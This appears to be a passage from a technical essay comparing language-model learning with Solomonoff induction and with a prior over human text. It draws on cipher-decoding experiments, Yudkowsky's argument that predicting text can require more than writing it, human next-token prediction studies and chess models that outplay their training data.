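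Real networks generalize, so they must have some bias of this kind. It has to come from the architecture, the starting parameters, the optimizer, or the choice of data. How closely this bias resembles a weighting by program length is an open question.

### Counting parameter settings

One possible source of the bias is the map from parameters to functions. Many settings of a network's parameters compute the same function, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others. If simple functions correspond to more settings, choosing parameters at random favors them. Ebtekar and colleagues cite Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018) and Mingard and colleagues (2025) as indications of such a bias. The 2025 work is the experiment with small networks and true-or-false inputs.

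Ebtekar and colleagues also describe a 2024 theorem by Buzaglo and colleagues that in wide networks, functions a much narrower network could compute take up a disproportionately large share of the possible parameter settings. This resembles a preference for short programs, because a narrow network can encode a small circuit. But a short program that runs for a long time may need a very large circuit, and Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs.

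A stronger theoretical result would connect Bayesian learning over parameters directly to programs. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) derives an upper bound on the prediction error of Bayesian learning on neural networks, including on data that differ from the training distribution. SLT is singular learning theory, which analyzes Bayesian learning when many parameter settings are equivalent, and AIT is algorithmic information theory, the theory of Kolmogorov complexity.

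A simple counting argument shows how such a connection can arise:

1. Take a network that repeatedly reads its own output, and suppose its parameters contain N bits. If it is large enough, it can simulate a universal machine with limited time and memory.
2. Suppose S bits of the parameters have to take particular values to implement this machine, and ℓ more bits store a program of length ℓ.
3. If the remaining N − S − ℓ bits have no effect on the output, they can take any values. The program therefore has 2^(N−S−ℓ) settings out of 2^N, a share of 2^(−S−ℓ).
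4. A Bayesian who starts with equal weight on every setting gives the program that share as its prior weight. By the regret bound for mixtures, the total loss exceeds the program's by at most S + ℓ bits.

A preference for short programs arises without being built in, because shorter programs leave more of the network's parameters free, just as they leave more of a universal machine's random input bits unused.

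The argument depends on how efficiently a network can store programs. If each bit of a program fixes ten bits of the parameters, one more program bit lowers the program's prior weight by a factor of about 1,000, whereas the universal prior would halve it. The simulator might also require millions of bits, which would make the guarantee useless on small datasets. But a network may have ways to compute the same function that fix fewer parameter bits than simulating a machine does, and those would add to the function's prior weight.

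The network must also be able to reuse its own output. A transformer that predicts in a single pass has fixed depth, so the same counting would favor functions with small circuits. The preference for simplicity that Wurgaft and colleagues measured in their transformers likewise did not follow the universal prior's 2^(−K).

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Developers train networks by gradient descent rather than Bayesian updating. A Bayesian learner considers every parameter setting and weights it by how well it predicts the data. Gradient descent starts from one random setting and repeatedly makes small changes to lower the loss on a batch of examples, ending with a single setting. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* says that the theory treats networks as Bayesian learners, so its results, like Bushnaq's bound, do not automatically apply to networks trained the usual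 way. A participant in the discussion of *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* thinks gradient descent and Bayesian updating are completely different learning algorithms in typical cases, because gradient descent only searches locally.

A hidden parity problem shows how large the difference can be. Each input is a string of 50 random bits, and the label shows whether a secret set of positions contains an odd number of ones. There are 2⁵⁰ possible sets, so a program needs only about 50 bits to specify the right one. Each labeled example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so after 60 examples the chance that any wrong set still fits is only about one in a thousand. A Bayesian who considers all the sets therefore learns the rule from very few examples.

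Gradient descent gets almost no useful signal, because a wrong set gives the right label half the time, even if it differs from the secret set in only one position. Getting closer to the secret set therefore doesn't lower the loss until the match is exact. When the secret set is large, a network trained in small steps may never find it, even though the solution has a short program and may take up a large share of the parameter settings compared with other functions that fit.

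Shaw's finding that standard optimizers missed a simple solution, even though the training objective favored it, is a practical example of the same kind of failure. Ebtekar and colleagues cite contrary evidence from experiments in which researchers searched for parameters at random until they found settings that fit the training data, and the resulting networks generalized well. If random search works, much of the bias toward simple functions must already be present in the parameter space, and gradient descent may often find such functions because they occupy so much of that space. This seems plausible for easy problems, but random search is far too slow to check it on a large language model.

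Another proposed mechanism depends on the size of the parameters. Ebtekar and colleagues describe work by Jacot on residual networks, which, like transformers, add each layer's output to its input. The work shows that, under certain assumptions, one measure of parameter size in these networks is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. But it is unclear whether practical optimizers minimize that measure.

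Even a perfect Bayesian bias in training would not settle the context claim. The 26 checkpoints that Zenil and colleagues measured all came from ordinary training, yet they differed greatly in how well they predicted from context.

### An ideal for training on many documents

Solomonoff induction, as usually defined, predicts one sequence, whereas a language model trains on many separate documents. Young (2026) argues in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that joining the documents into a single sequence adds information that was not in them. If the documents were sorted alphabetically, for example, the predictor would also learn the sorting rule.

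Young's alternative starts with a prior over universal machines, called a hyperprior. Each machine U has its own universal prior P_U over documents. After a set of documents X, the prediction for a new document x is

P(x | X) = Σ_U (weight of U after X) × P_U(x)

Each machine's weight is its original weight multiplied by the probabilities it assigned to the documents in X, then rescaled, so the order of the documents doesn't matter. If one machine assigns every document twice the probability that another does, ten documents shift the odds between them by a factor of 1,024.

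The usual mixture bound applies. If the process that generates the documents has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ in the hyperprior, the excess loss over the whole collection is at most 1,000 bits. For a million documents, that averages at most a thousandth of a bit per document.

Young proves that mixing universal priors in this way produces the same class of priors as ordinary Solomonoff induction. Training on documents is then equivalent to replacing one universal machine with another that gives shorter codes to the patterns in those documents. This clarifies Wan and Mei's step of building the trained model into the machine, which would be legitimate for an ideal learner because its new machine follows from its old one and the data by Bayes' rule. Nobody has shown that gradient descent produces a similar machine.

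Young's evidence from practice is limited. He cites a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues, which found that models train better when attention cannot cross from one document to another in the same training sequence. That fits a theory in which documents are separate, but it might also happen because unrelated text is a distraction. Wan and Mei's experiment, which Young describes as fine-tuning on difficult examples, only put the examples in the prompt and never changed the parameters, so it is not evidence about training.

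The assumption that document order carries no information is debatable for human writing, because news articles respond to earlier articles and websites copy one another. Treating documents as independent samples from one fixed process discards some of this structure, which a single chronological sequence would keep.

### Universal induction with background knowledge

Ebtekar and colleagues choose the universal machine differently, by giving it access to all the information an observer already has. They call this information, q, the observer's vantage point. How short a program can be then depends on q. For example, the full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a web address is enough to specify it for a computer with an internet connection, and the title is enough for a reader who owns a copy.

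Write M^q for the universal prior on this machine. For any other predictor p and any data x, Ebtekar and colleagues prove that

loss of M^q on x − loss of p on x ≤ log₂(M^{p,q}(x) / M^q(x)) + constant

M^{p,q} is the universal prior given p's code as well as q. The right side is therefore the number of bits that p's code would save in predicting x, beyond what q already provides, plus a constant that depends only on the underlying machine. If p contains 500 bits of the answers to a test, it may beat M^q by about 500 bits. But if a short command can find or construct p from q, p can beat M^q by very little.

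This is a better answer to the problem of choosing a machine than pointing out that any two differ by a constant. If q contains the internet and all published software, a short command can select a programming language that suits human data, so starting from an unsuitable machine makes little difference. But M^q is no longer a neutral starting point. A prior over programs with access to the internet already contains most of what a language model learns in pretraining, so it is an ideal for the finished model but doesn't explain how training got there.

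Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that algorithmic information theory provides the only known answer to the No Free Lunch problem for learning from past problems. Their theorem gives M^q an unusually broad guarantee. But M^q is uncomputable, and a network with a much narrower bias, for instance towards small circuits, could still generalize well on the problems people give it. The difference matters for the hidden parity problem, which M^q would solve quickly and gradient descent probably would not.

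Ebtekar and colleagues call their evidence about real networks preliminary, and part of it is not independent, because they cite Wan and Mei's paper for the view that in-context learning resembles Solomonoff induction. They also conclude that training on the output of random programs cannot by itself explain success on new inputs, because No Free Lunch applies to that data too. They therefore propose measuring how close architectures and training algorithms come to a universal bias before receiving any data.

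## Universal prior or prior over human text

A model trained on text assigns a probability to every sequence of tokens, including sequences unlike anything people write. Researchers describe the prior behind these probabilities in three ways. Wan and Mei, among others, consider it an approximation of the universal prior. The researcher who tested GPT-2 on program outputs expects it to resemble a universal prior conditioned on background information. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, come closest to a third view, in which the prior covers what people write and works on other sequences only if they resemble text.

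These views differ on which sequences a model should find easy to predict:

| View of the prior | Counting upwards (short program, common in text) | Sums in base nine (short program, rare in text) | Atomic weights (long program, common in text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Universal, conditioned on human knowledge | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Over human text | Easy | Uncertain | Easy |

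Language models can reproduce many facts, such as atomic weights, which counts against the first view unless the universal machine already contains human knowledge. The second and third views differ mainly on simple patterns that are rare in text.

### Conditioning on what people have written

Let h be everything people have written, joined into one long sequence. After reading h, Solomonoff induction would give a new sequence x the probability

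M(x | h) = M(h followed by x) / M(h)

The probability of x given a body of human text h can be much higher than M(x). For example, listing the atomic weights of 118 elements to four digits takes about 1,570 bits from scratch, but if h includes a chemistry textbook, a program can copy the table with far fewer additional bits. Ebtekar and colleagues formalize a similar idea with their prior M^q.

The conditional prior is still universal because a program can print h and then run any other program to print x. The bits that describe h count in both M(h followed by x) and M(h), so they largely cancel, leaving roughly the bits needed to mark where h ends and switch to the new program. Human knowledge can therefore greatly improve the predictions for x, but it can worsen the total loss by only a limited number of bits, whatever x is, a guarantee that a prior over human text lacks.

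### Whether the difference is only a choice of machine

One could reply that a prior over human text is just the universal prior of an unusual machine, on which typical human writing has short programs. The theorem of Grau-Moya and colleagues on program distributions allows a great deal of freedom in choosing the machine. But every universal prior has to pass a test called domination. A prior ρ dominates M if some constant c greater than zero satisfies

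ρ(x) ≥ c · M(x) for every sequence x

In bits, the loss of ρ may exceed the loss of M by at most log₂(1/c), however long the sequence is.

Suppose a model reads an endless run of zeros and always assigns a total probability of one in a million to all other symbols. Its loss is −log₂(0.999999), or about 0.00000144 bits per token, which adds up to 1.4 bits over a million tokens and 1,443 bits over a billion. The BrainPhoque program `+[>.<]` prints zeros forever unless something stops it, so the universal prior for that machine loses at most 16.8 bits in total. After a billion tokens, the model has lost at least 1,426 bits more than the universal prior, and the gap grows without bound.

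A standard transformer gives every token at least some minimum probability because it rescales its internal numbers before the output layer, which limits how far apart the scores of different tokens can be. A limited context has a similar effect, because once zeros fill the context, further zeros provide no new evidence. Leaving some probability for other tokens also makes sense for human text, since every real document ends.

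No choice of machine makes the model's prior strictly universal. Every computable predictor fails the domination test on some sequence, but this model fails it on one of the simplest possible.

The failure matters little in practice at ordinary lengths. Laplace's rule reserves a shrinking probability for a symbol other than zero as the zeros accumulate, yet it loses 20 bits over a million zeros, compared with the model's 1.4. The model's total loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule only after about 17 million tokens. Sterkenburg's objection that every predictor has some machine that fits it also applies to the argument about machines on sequences of limited length. The size of the shortfall is more informative than whether a suitable machine exists. Over a long document, a total shortfall of 20 bits hardly matters, but a shortfall of 0.1 bits per token matters a great deal.

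### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns HAL into IBM. Every shift follows the same rule, but some are much more common in text. McCoy and colleagues found that shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common in C4, a large collection of web text. A shift of 1 is the natural first example in explanations, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers.

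They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode 100 sentences from a news site at each of the 25 possible shifts. The prompt stated the shift and included an example. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences for shifts of 1, 3, and 13, but fewer than 3% for every other shift. They found similar gaps for other tasks, all with GPT-4 as it was in 2023:

| Common task | Accuracy | Rare task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
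| Decode a shift of 1 | 82% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |

Sorting numbers serves as a control because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4's accuracy was similar for the two, at 82% and 80%. However, frequency did not explain every result. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents from C4.

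These results are strong evidence that text frequency matters, but a Bayesian prior over human text would not produce them either. A shift of 13 is about 60 times as common on the web as a shift of 2, so such a prior would favor it by only 5.9 bits. The prompt states the shift, and even a few encoded words would normally provide more evidence than that. Imperfect training is the likelier cause, since Li and Teng's bounds allow large errors on rare tasks. If so, frequency determines which rules the network learns to carry out.

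Accuracy also depended on how probable the correct answer was. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of sentences made of probable word sequences but only 13% of sentences made of improbable ones. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. If the calculation is exact, only the correct answer fits the encoded text, so its prior probability is irrelevant. If the calculation is imprecise, the encoded text might favor the correct answer over a wrong one by only 99 to 1. A wrong answer that is 1,000 times more probable as a sentence would then be about 10 times more probable overall.

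### Repetitions with intermediate reasoning

GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers much better when it wrote out its steps. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024), decoding seven-letter strings one letter at a time raised its average accuracy across all shifts to 32%. Accuracy fell as the number of places to count increased, but recovered for shifts near 25, where a model can count forwards instead. This suggests that GPT-4 was carrying out the rule, with some chance of error at each place. But accuracy rose sharply at 13, the shift that requires the most counting, so familiarity still mattered. When only the probability of the answer varied, accuracy ranged from 26% to 70%.

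When Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers, GPT-4 solved the equivalent task almost perfectly. It could do the arithmetic but could not fully transfer that ability to letters. A universal predictor would need only a short program to translate between the two formats.

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, reduced the performance gap between common and rare tasks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show* that o1 decoded shift ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answers were probable, but did better on 13, the common shift, when they were less probable. It also generated many more reasoning tokens for the rare shift, so some of the effect of rarity had moved from accuracy to the amount of computation. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable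 answers to 92% for the most probable.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o on texts made of real words and texts made of nonsense words, with 25 texts of each kind. Without any worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o decoded these shares correctly:

| Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

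Musawi and Lu suspect that GPT-4o had memorized the encoded forms of some English words, which would explain why a shift of 3 was easiest for real words but not for nonsense. However, knowledge of English also helps to correct a wrongly decoded letter, and any good Bayesian predictor would use it, so part of the gap between real words and nonsense can be explained without memorization.

The gap between common and rare shifts has since become small in at least one setting. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on all 25 shifts with a short instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of the words, and OpenAI's o3-mini decoded 98.4% at its highest reasoning setting. All the words came from the most probable group in Prabhakar and colleagues' dataset, so the test does not show whether improbable answers still cause errors. The models date from early 2025 or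 before. *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, April 2026) reported that newer models could read an encoded message even without extended reasoning, but the message used a shift of 13, which GPT-4 could often decode in 2023.

Performance has also improved somewhat on Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet and is rarer in text than Caesar's cipher. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the reasoning model o4-mini did much better on it than GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a dedicated reasoning model, did better still.

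These improvements show that language models can learn to apply rules well beyond the most familiar cases. They are weaker evidence about the prior learned from text alone, because reasoning models are also trained on problems and can take many intermediate steps before answering. A model could give the right decoding a low probability as the immediate next text and still find it by working through the letters.

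### Measuring a prior over shifts

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tried to measure the prior itself. They gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced each one. A random string contains no evidence for any shift, so any consistent preference must come from something other than the string. The researchers averaged the models' log probabilities for the 26 possible answers, including no shift, and converted the averages into a distribution.

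None of the three distributions was uniform. The two Gemma 3 models favored a few small shifts, and the larger model strongly favored one of them. The researchers suggest that Caesar's shift of 3 may be responsible. Llama 3.2 spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts.

The result does not distinguish well between a universal prior and a prior over human text, because small numbers are common in text and also have short codes. A strong preference for 13 would have distinguished them better. The models may also tend to give certain numbers as answers, whatever the question. Asking the same models to choose a number between 0 and 25 in an unrelated task would help separate these explanations.

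### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Another way to reduce the influence of familiar text is to change one assumption in a common task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked models to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11, and 16. For example, 35 + 46 is 81 in base 10, 82 in base 9, and 80 in base 11. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, while bases 9 and 11 are rare, so this choice separates the effect of a base's unfamiliarity from the effect of its distance from base 10. Wu and colleagues also asked for the number that follows a given one in each base, to check that a model understood the changed rule.

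Changing the base in a program for addition requires changing only one number, which takes a few bits. Both versions of the universal prior therefore imply that a predictor should adapt quickly once the prompt makes the base clear. According to McCoy and colleagues, models reliably did worse on the altered tasks, which also included running Python code as if lists started at position 1 instead of 0.

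*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) summarizes the same work, which covered 11 tasks and tested GPT-4, Claude, and PaLM 2. It reports that the models showed some ability to solve tasks abstractly but often relied on narrow procedures that do not transfer easily. This is evidence against both pure recitation and a universal prior. The models tested are several generations old, and the progress on ciphers suggests that newer ones would do considerably better, at least when they can reason before answering.

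In a more controlled experiment, researchers trained a small model from scratch on letter shifts and similar transformations. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic over pattern* reports that the model's written reasoning worked best on problems close to its training data and often failed after moderate changes to the task, length, or format. Because the researchers controlled all of the training data, they could rule out unnoticed overlap with the test problems. But training only on letter transformations does little to push a small model toward general rules, so a model trained on the whole internet may not fail in the same way.

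### Models as compressions of internet text

The third view also finds some support in Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They studied lossy compression, which permanently discards information, as JPEG does with fine details of color. Their question was how much a network's internal numbers (Z) retain about the preceding text (X) and the following text (Y). They measured this with mutual information, written I, which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another on average, and calculated the ratio

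optimality = I(Y; Z) / I(X; Z)

A ratio near 1 means that nearly everything the network retains about the input also helps to predict what follows.

In a 7-billion-parameter model, both quantities rose early in pretraining. The network then slowly discarded information about the input and moved towards the limit. The measurements used 10,000 samples of web text from C4. Smaller models compressed less well late in training. Across six families of models, better compression correlated with higher scores on six benchmarks.

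Which information is worth keeping depends on the source. In the companion essay *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin points out that an MP3 of a dog whistle would probably lose the entire signal, because the format discards sounds that people cannot hear. He describes a language model as a lossy compression of a biased sample of human language. A network adapted to such a sample might discard details of a prompt that are useless for predicting ordinary text but essential to some unfamiliar rule.

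The measurements do not show that this happens. They mostly use single tokens for X and Y, because longer stretches of text are too varied to measure reliably, and they use only web text. An ideal Bayesian predictor could also score well, because programs that generate web text need to retain only what is relevant to the next tokens. Repeating the measurements on the output of unfamiliar programs would test whether the network discards information that those programs make relevant.

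### How broad human text is

The best argument for a more general prior is that human text includes more than prose. McCoy and colleagues count code as part of internet text, and training data also contain mathematics and tables of measurements. Predicting these requires a model to track variables, copy structures, continue numerical patterns, and apply rules that the document defines. Chinchilla's ability to compress images and speech suggests that some of these skills carry over to other formats. Raventós and colleagues also found that a network trained on enough different tasks can learn a more general method than its training examples require.

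In principle, a prior over human text could be universal. Suppose one document in a million were the output of a random program with no limit on its length or running time, and the rest were ordinary prose. The mixture over all documents would give the universal prior a weight of one in a million, so its total loss would never exceed that of the universal prior by more than 20 bits.

Real text differs from samples of a universal prior because people choose which programs to write and stop them after a limited time. Much of the code on the internet also appears without its output, so a model can learn to predict what programmers type without learning to predict what their programs print. The breadth of human text makes wide generalization plausible, but it doesn't bound the loss on the output of every short program.

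### Domains people have not written about

Suppose a new instrument produces readings that follow a short equation nobody has published. Under the universal prior, the length of a program for that equation limits the total loss on the predictable part of the readings. Under the conditional prior, the limit may be much lower, because the program can reuse mathematics from human writing. A prior over human text gives no such limit. It may work well if the readings resemble a published time series, but otherwise it may work badly even if the equation is very simple.

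Some evidence from artificial tasks favors the third view. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that popular language models did worse than simple language-model baselines on newly generated tasks. Human knowledge would not make a universal predictor do this badly unless the predictor gave the simple baselines very little weight or saw too few examples to recover. However, the models are from January 2025 or earlier, and a predictor with a large but fixed shortfall could also do poorly on short tasks.

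Longer sequences would separate the views better. One could encode new English text with a randomly chosen substitution for all 26 letters and measure a model's log loss on the result. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ such substitutions, so specifying one takes about 88 bits. Under the conditional prior, the total loss should exceed the loss on the original English by at most about 88 bits, plus a few more to describe this type of cipher. A model with a persistent extra loss of 0.1 bits per letter would instead accumulate 1,000 extra bits over 10,000 letters.

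The test would compare the model's loss on the encoded text with its loss on the original English, so it wouldn't require calculating the universal prior. It would have to score both texts letter by letter, because a tokenizer splits encoded words into more pieces. If the total excess loss on the encoded text levels off, that would support the conditional prior for this kind of sequence. If it keeps growing, the cause could be a prior confined to familiar text or too little computation per token to work out the substitution. Repeating the test with time to reason before each prediction would help distinguish these causes.

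## Whether perfect prediction of human text requires superhuman intelligence

A prior over human text may be narrower than the universal prior, but some human text is extremely hard to predict. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that language models learn to predict text, and that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. He is replying to the common argument that a network trained to imitate human writing can't become more capable than the writers. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states a version of that argument for imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from demonstrations. On this view, the quality of the demonstrations limits even a perfect imitator.

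### Text that is harder to predict than to write

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* takes some of its examples from cryptography. A hash function turns any text into a short string, and it is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. If a web page lists a hash followed by the text that produced it, whoever made the page only had to compute the hash from the text, but a predictor that reads from left to right has to work out the text from the hash.

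Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to produce. A scientific paper describes its methods before its results, so a predictor has to work out in advance what the researchers learned by running the experiment. An author may spend an hour on a few lines of verse, but a network gets only one pass through its layers for each token. A person making up nonsense words can say anything, but a predictor would need to know that person extremely well to give the right word a probability of 20%.

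People also make mistakes. Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character. She has to work out which mistakes the character would make, and making them on stage doesn't mean she is equally error-prone.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. He argued that a good enough predictor could therefore work out, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree," what a person with far greater mental ability than anyone alive would do.

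This goes further than Yudkowsky's examples. Training scores a model only on text that somebody wrote. If a prompt describes a person wiser than anyone alive, the most likely continuation is a human author's attempt to write such a character, so a perfect predictor would predict that attempt. A model that did better than the author would be useful, but it would depart from its training objective. Sutskever later sounded less confident about how far models extrapolate. In November 2025, he suggested to Patel that inadequate generalization might help explain why models do better on evaluations than in real use.

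These arguments can support three claims of very different strength:

1. The best possible predictor of human text would have abilities that no human has.
2. Training on human text continues to reward improvement beyond human ability.
3. Real models become superhuman through this training.

The hash example is enough to show that perfect prediction of human text would require superhuman intelligence, since no human can reverse a good hash function. It is not evidence that real models will learn to reverse one.

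### What the best predictor cannot know

Even a perfect predictor would often be uncertain. It gives each possible next token the probability with which that token follows the context, so its expected log loss equals the entropy of the text. For example, if a word has a 20% chance of coming next, the predictor's loss is about 2.3 bits whenever that word occurs.

Suppose a paper reports how many of 100 patients recovered after taking a drug, and each patient had a 60% chance of recovery. A predictor that uses this exact chance still loses about 4.3 bits on average on the reported number. One that assigns equal probability to every number from 0 to 100 loses 6.7 bits. Complete knowledge of the drug's effect therefore reduces the loss by only about 2.3 bits, and the remaining loss is due to chance.

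The best predictor is calibrated and also uses everything in the preceding text that bears on the next token. A predictor that always assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language is calibrated but ignores the context. Nobody knows the entropy of human text given a long context, so it is unclear how far a more capable model could reduce the loss below that of current models.

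### Predicting a prime factor

Yudkowsky also mentions lists that give the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves. Suppose a document gives the product of two random 1,024-bit primes and then one of the primes. There are about 2¹⁰¹³ primes of that size, so a predictor that can't factor the product loses about 1,013 bits on the prime. A predictor with unlimited computation can find both factors by trying every candidate, and it loses only 1 bit because either factor could be the one given.

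The document is easier to predict if it gives the primes before the product, because the predictor then only has to multiply them. The unlimited predictor has the same expected total loss in both orders, because the probability of the whole document doesn't depend on which part comes first. Solomonoff induction can also predict the primes from the product. A short program can choose two primes at random and print their product first, and conditioning on the product leaves only the runs that chose the right primes.

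No known method lets an ordinary computer factor such a product in a practical time, so a predictor with limited computation can't collect most of the 1,000 bits. It could collect some of them, because Don Coppersmith showed in 1996 how to use the product and the first half of a prime's digits to calculate the rest quickly. An efficient predictor would have to guess only the first half or so. The pseudorandom sequences discussed earlier pose the same kind of obstacle.

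Learning to factor would also barely reduce the loss. If one document in a billion is of this kind, saving 1,000 bits on it lowers the average loss by a millionth of a bit per document. A skill that saved a tenth of a bit on one token in a hundred would save one bit per 1,000-token document, a million times as much.

Memorization is also a much easier way to lower the training loss. A collection of ten billion documents would contain ten of these, and storing ten primes takes only about 10,000 bits. The stored primes would not help predict a new document. One commenter on the post expected models to memorize very hard sequences, because they often train on the same text more than once.

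Yudkowsky acknowledges that GPT models won't factor large numbers and uses the example only to show, correctly, that a predictor may need more ability than the writer. But people can't factor these numbers either, so a model's failure to factor them doesn't show that it is less intelligent than humans. The more relevant skills are those that exceed human ability, need only a feasible amount of computation, and help predict a lot of text. Predicting an experiment's results from a description of its methods may be one such skill.

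### Objections and answers

The post says that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". A comment objected that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that in the limit, predicting the activity of a retina's light receptors is as hard as predicting text, because both require understanding everything that affects the input. The commenter argued that a comparison must specify a level of performance as well as a task. Functioning as a typical person is easier than predicting text almost perfectly, but hard to rank against predicting text at GPT-4's level, since people and GPT-4 would each fail at the other's task.

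Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar comparison based on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by predicting sensory input and correcting its errors. The essay describes this process as a close but inexact analogue of next-token training. If so, a system's training task is a poor guide to the kind of mind it becomes.

Yudkowsky answered that he was rebutting the argument that imitating human text can't produce abilities humans lack. He agreed that text prediction isn't harder in principle if one compares both tasks at perfect performance, and said he hadn't meant to claim otherwise. Readers continued to disagree in later reviews of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One accused Yudkowsky of advertising a strong claim and defending a weaker one. The objector maintained that the conclusion was right but the reasoning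 step was invalid. A defender took the disputed sentence to mean that a model with human ability could still improve at the training task, and Yudkowsky confirmed this reading.

He is right on that reading, because training rewards any reduction in log loss, whether or not a human could achieve it. But the reading doesn't settle how large the reward is or whether gradient descent can find the skill. A partly learned method may not reduce the loss at all, as in the hidden parity problem.

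Another commenter saw no reason to think that real architectures, with realistic limits on their size and training data, could ever predict text so well, and argued that the burden of proof lies with those who think they could. A defender replied that the post only denies that human-level text sets a ceiling, and does not claim that models will reach any particular level. The objection therefore does not refute the post's main point, but it is a good reply to anyone who uses the post to argue that pretraining will produce superhuman models.

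A different objection, which a commenter credited to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that a model's mistakes can compound when it generates text, because its own output becomes part of its context. If it wrongly writes in a chess commentary that the queen was captured, it may continue as though this were true and produce text less and less like anything people write. Others answered that prompts also differ from the training text, and that a model could notice and correct a mistake, as people do.

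The KL divergence makes this objection more precise. A perfect predictor's output has exactly the distribution of human text, so it doesn't drift. An imperfect predictor's excess loss adds up over tokens. If the excess is 0.001 bits per token, the divergence between human text and the model's text is 0.1 bits over 100 tokens, and by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any event differs by at most 0.19 between them. Over 10,000 tokens the divergence is 10 bits, and the inequality's bound is above 1, so it no longer limits the difference. Drift is possible at that length, though a large divergence doesn't mean that the text becomes nonsense.

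### How well people predict tokens

Small language models already predict tokens better than people do. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in passages of web text. They were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same dataset, and even GPT-Neo-125M, with 125 million parameters, was more accurate than every participant. Seven of the participants guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy ranged from 26% to 32%.

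Guessing the likeliest token is not quite what models train to do, so a second experiment estimated people's log loss. Nobody can give probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but people can compare two. The 54 participants saw the true next token beside one from GPT-2's smallest version and judged how likely each was. If h(x) is a person's probability for token x, and y is the true token, then

h(y) = 1 / Σₓ (h(x) / h(y))

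For example, suppose only three tokens are possible, and a person thinks the two wrong ones are half and a quarter as likely as the true one. The person's probability for the true token is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.57. The researchers estimated the full sum from a small sample of alternatives. People did worse than the smallest GPT-2 by this measure too.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Participants guessed tokens, which are sometimes odd fragments of words, and the accuracy gap was considerably smaller for whole-word tokens. In the second experiment, participants could choose only among eleven probabilities from 1% to 99%, and some found the scoring confusing. People are also bad at giving calibrated probabilities, and log loss penalizes miscalibration heavily. Participants guessed quickly, so the results don't show how well people could predict with more time and reference materials.

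Still, these small models were far worse than people at writing coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to spread its probability over all the plausible ones. A model can also lower its loss by predicting details that hardly affect whether a text makes sense, such as an author's punctuation habits. It can therefore surpass people at predicting tokens without having even human-level intelligence in the usual sense.

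A comparison closer to Yudkowsky's argument would use experimental results published after the model's training cutoff. Specialists and the model could both read the methods and give probabilities for each result. A model that gave more accurate probabilities than the specialists would have a predictive ability that matters well beyond predicting word choice.

### Chess models that outplay their sources

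Chess is a convenient test of whether a predictor can surpass the people it learns from, because players have numerical ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the text of games from the site Lichess. The models received the moves and results but no ratings, rules or picture of the board. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

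The first two reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. The successes also depended on sampling at a low temperature, which shifts probability towards the most likely moves. At temperatures near zero, a model almost always plays its most probable move.

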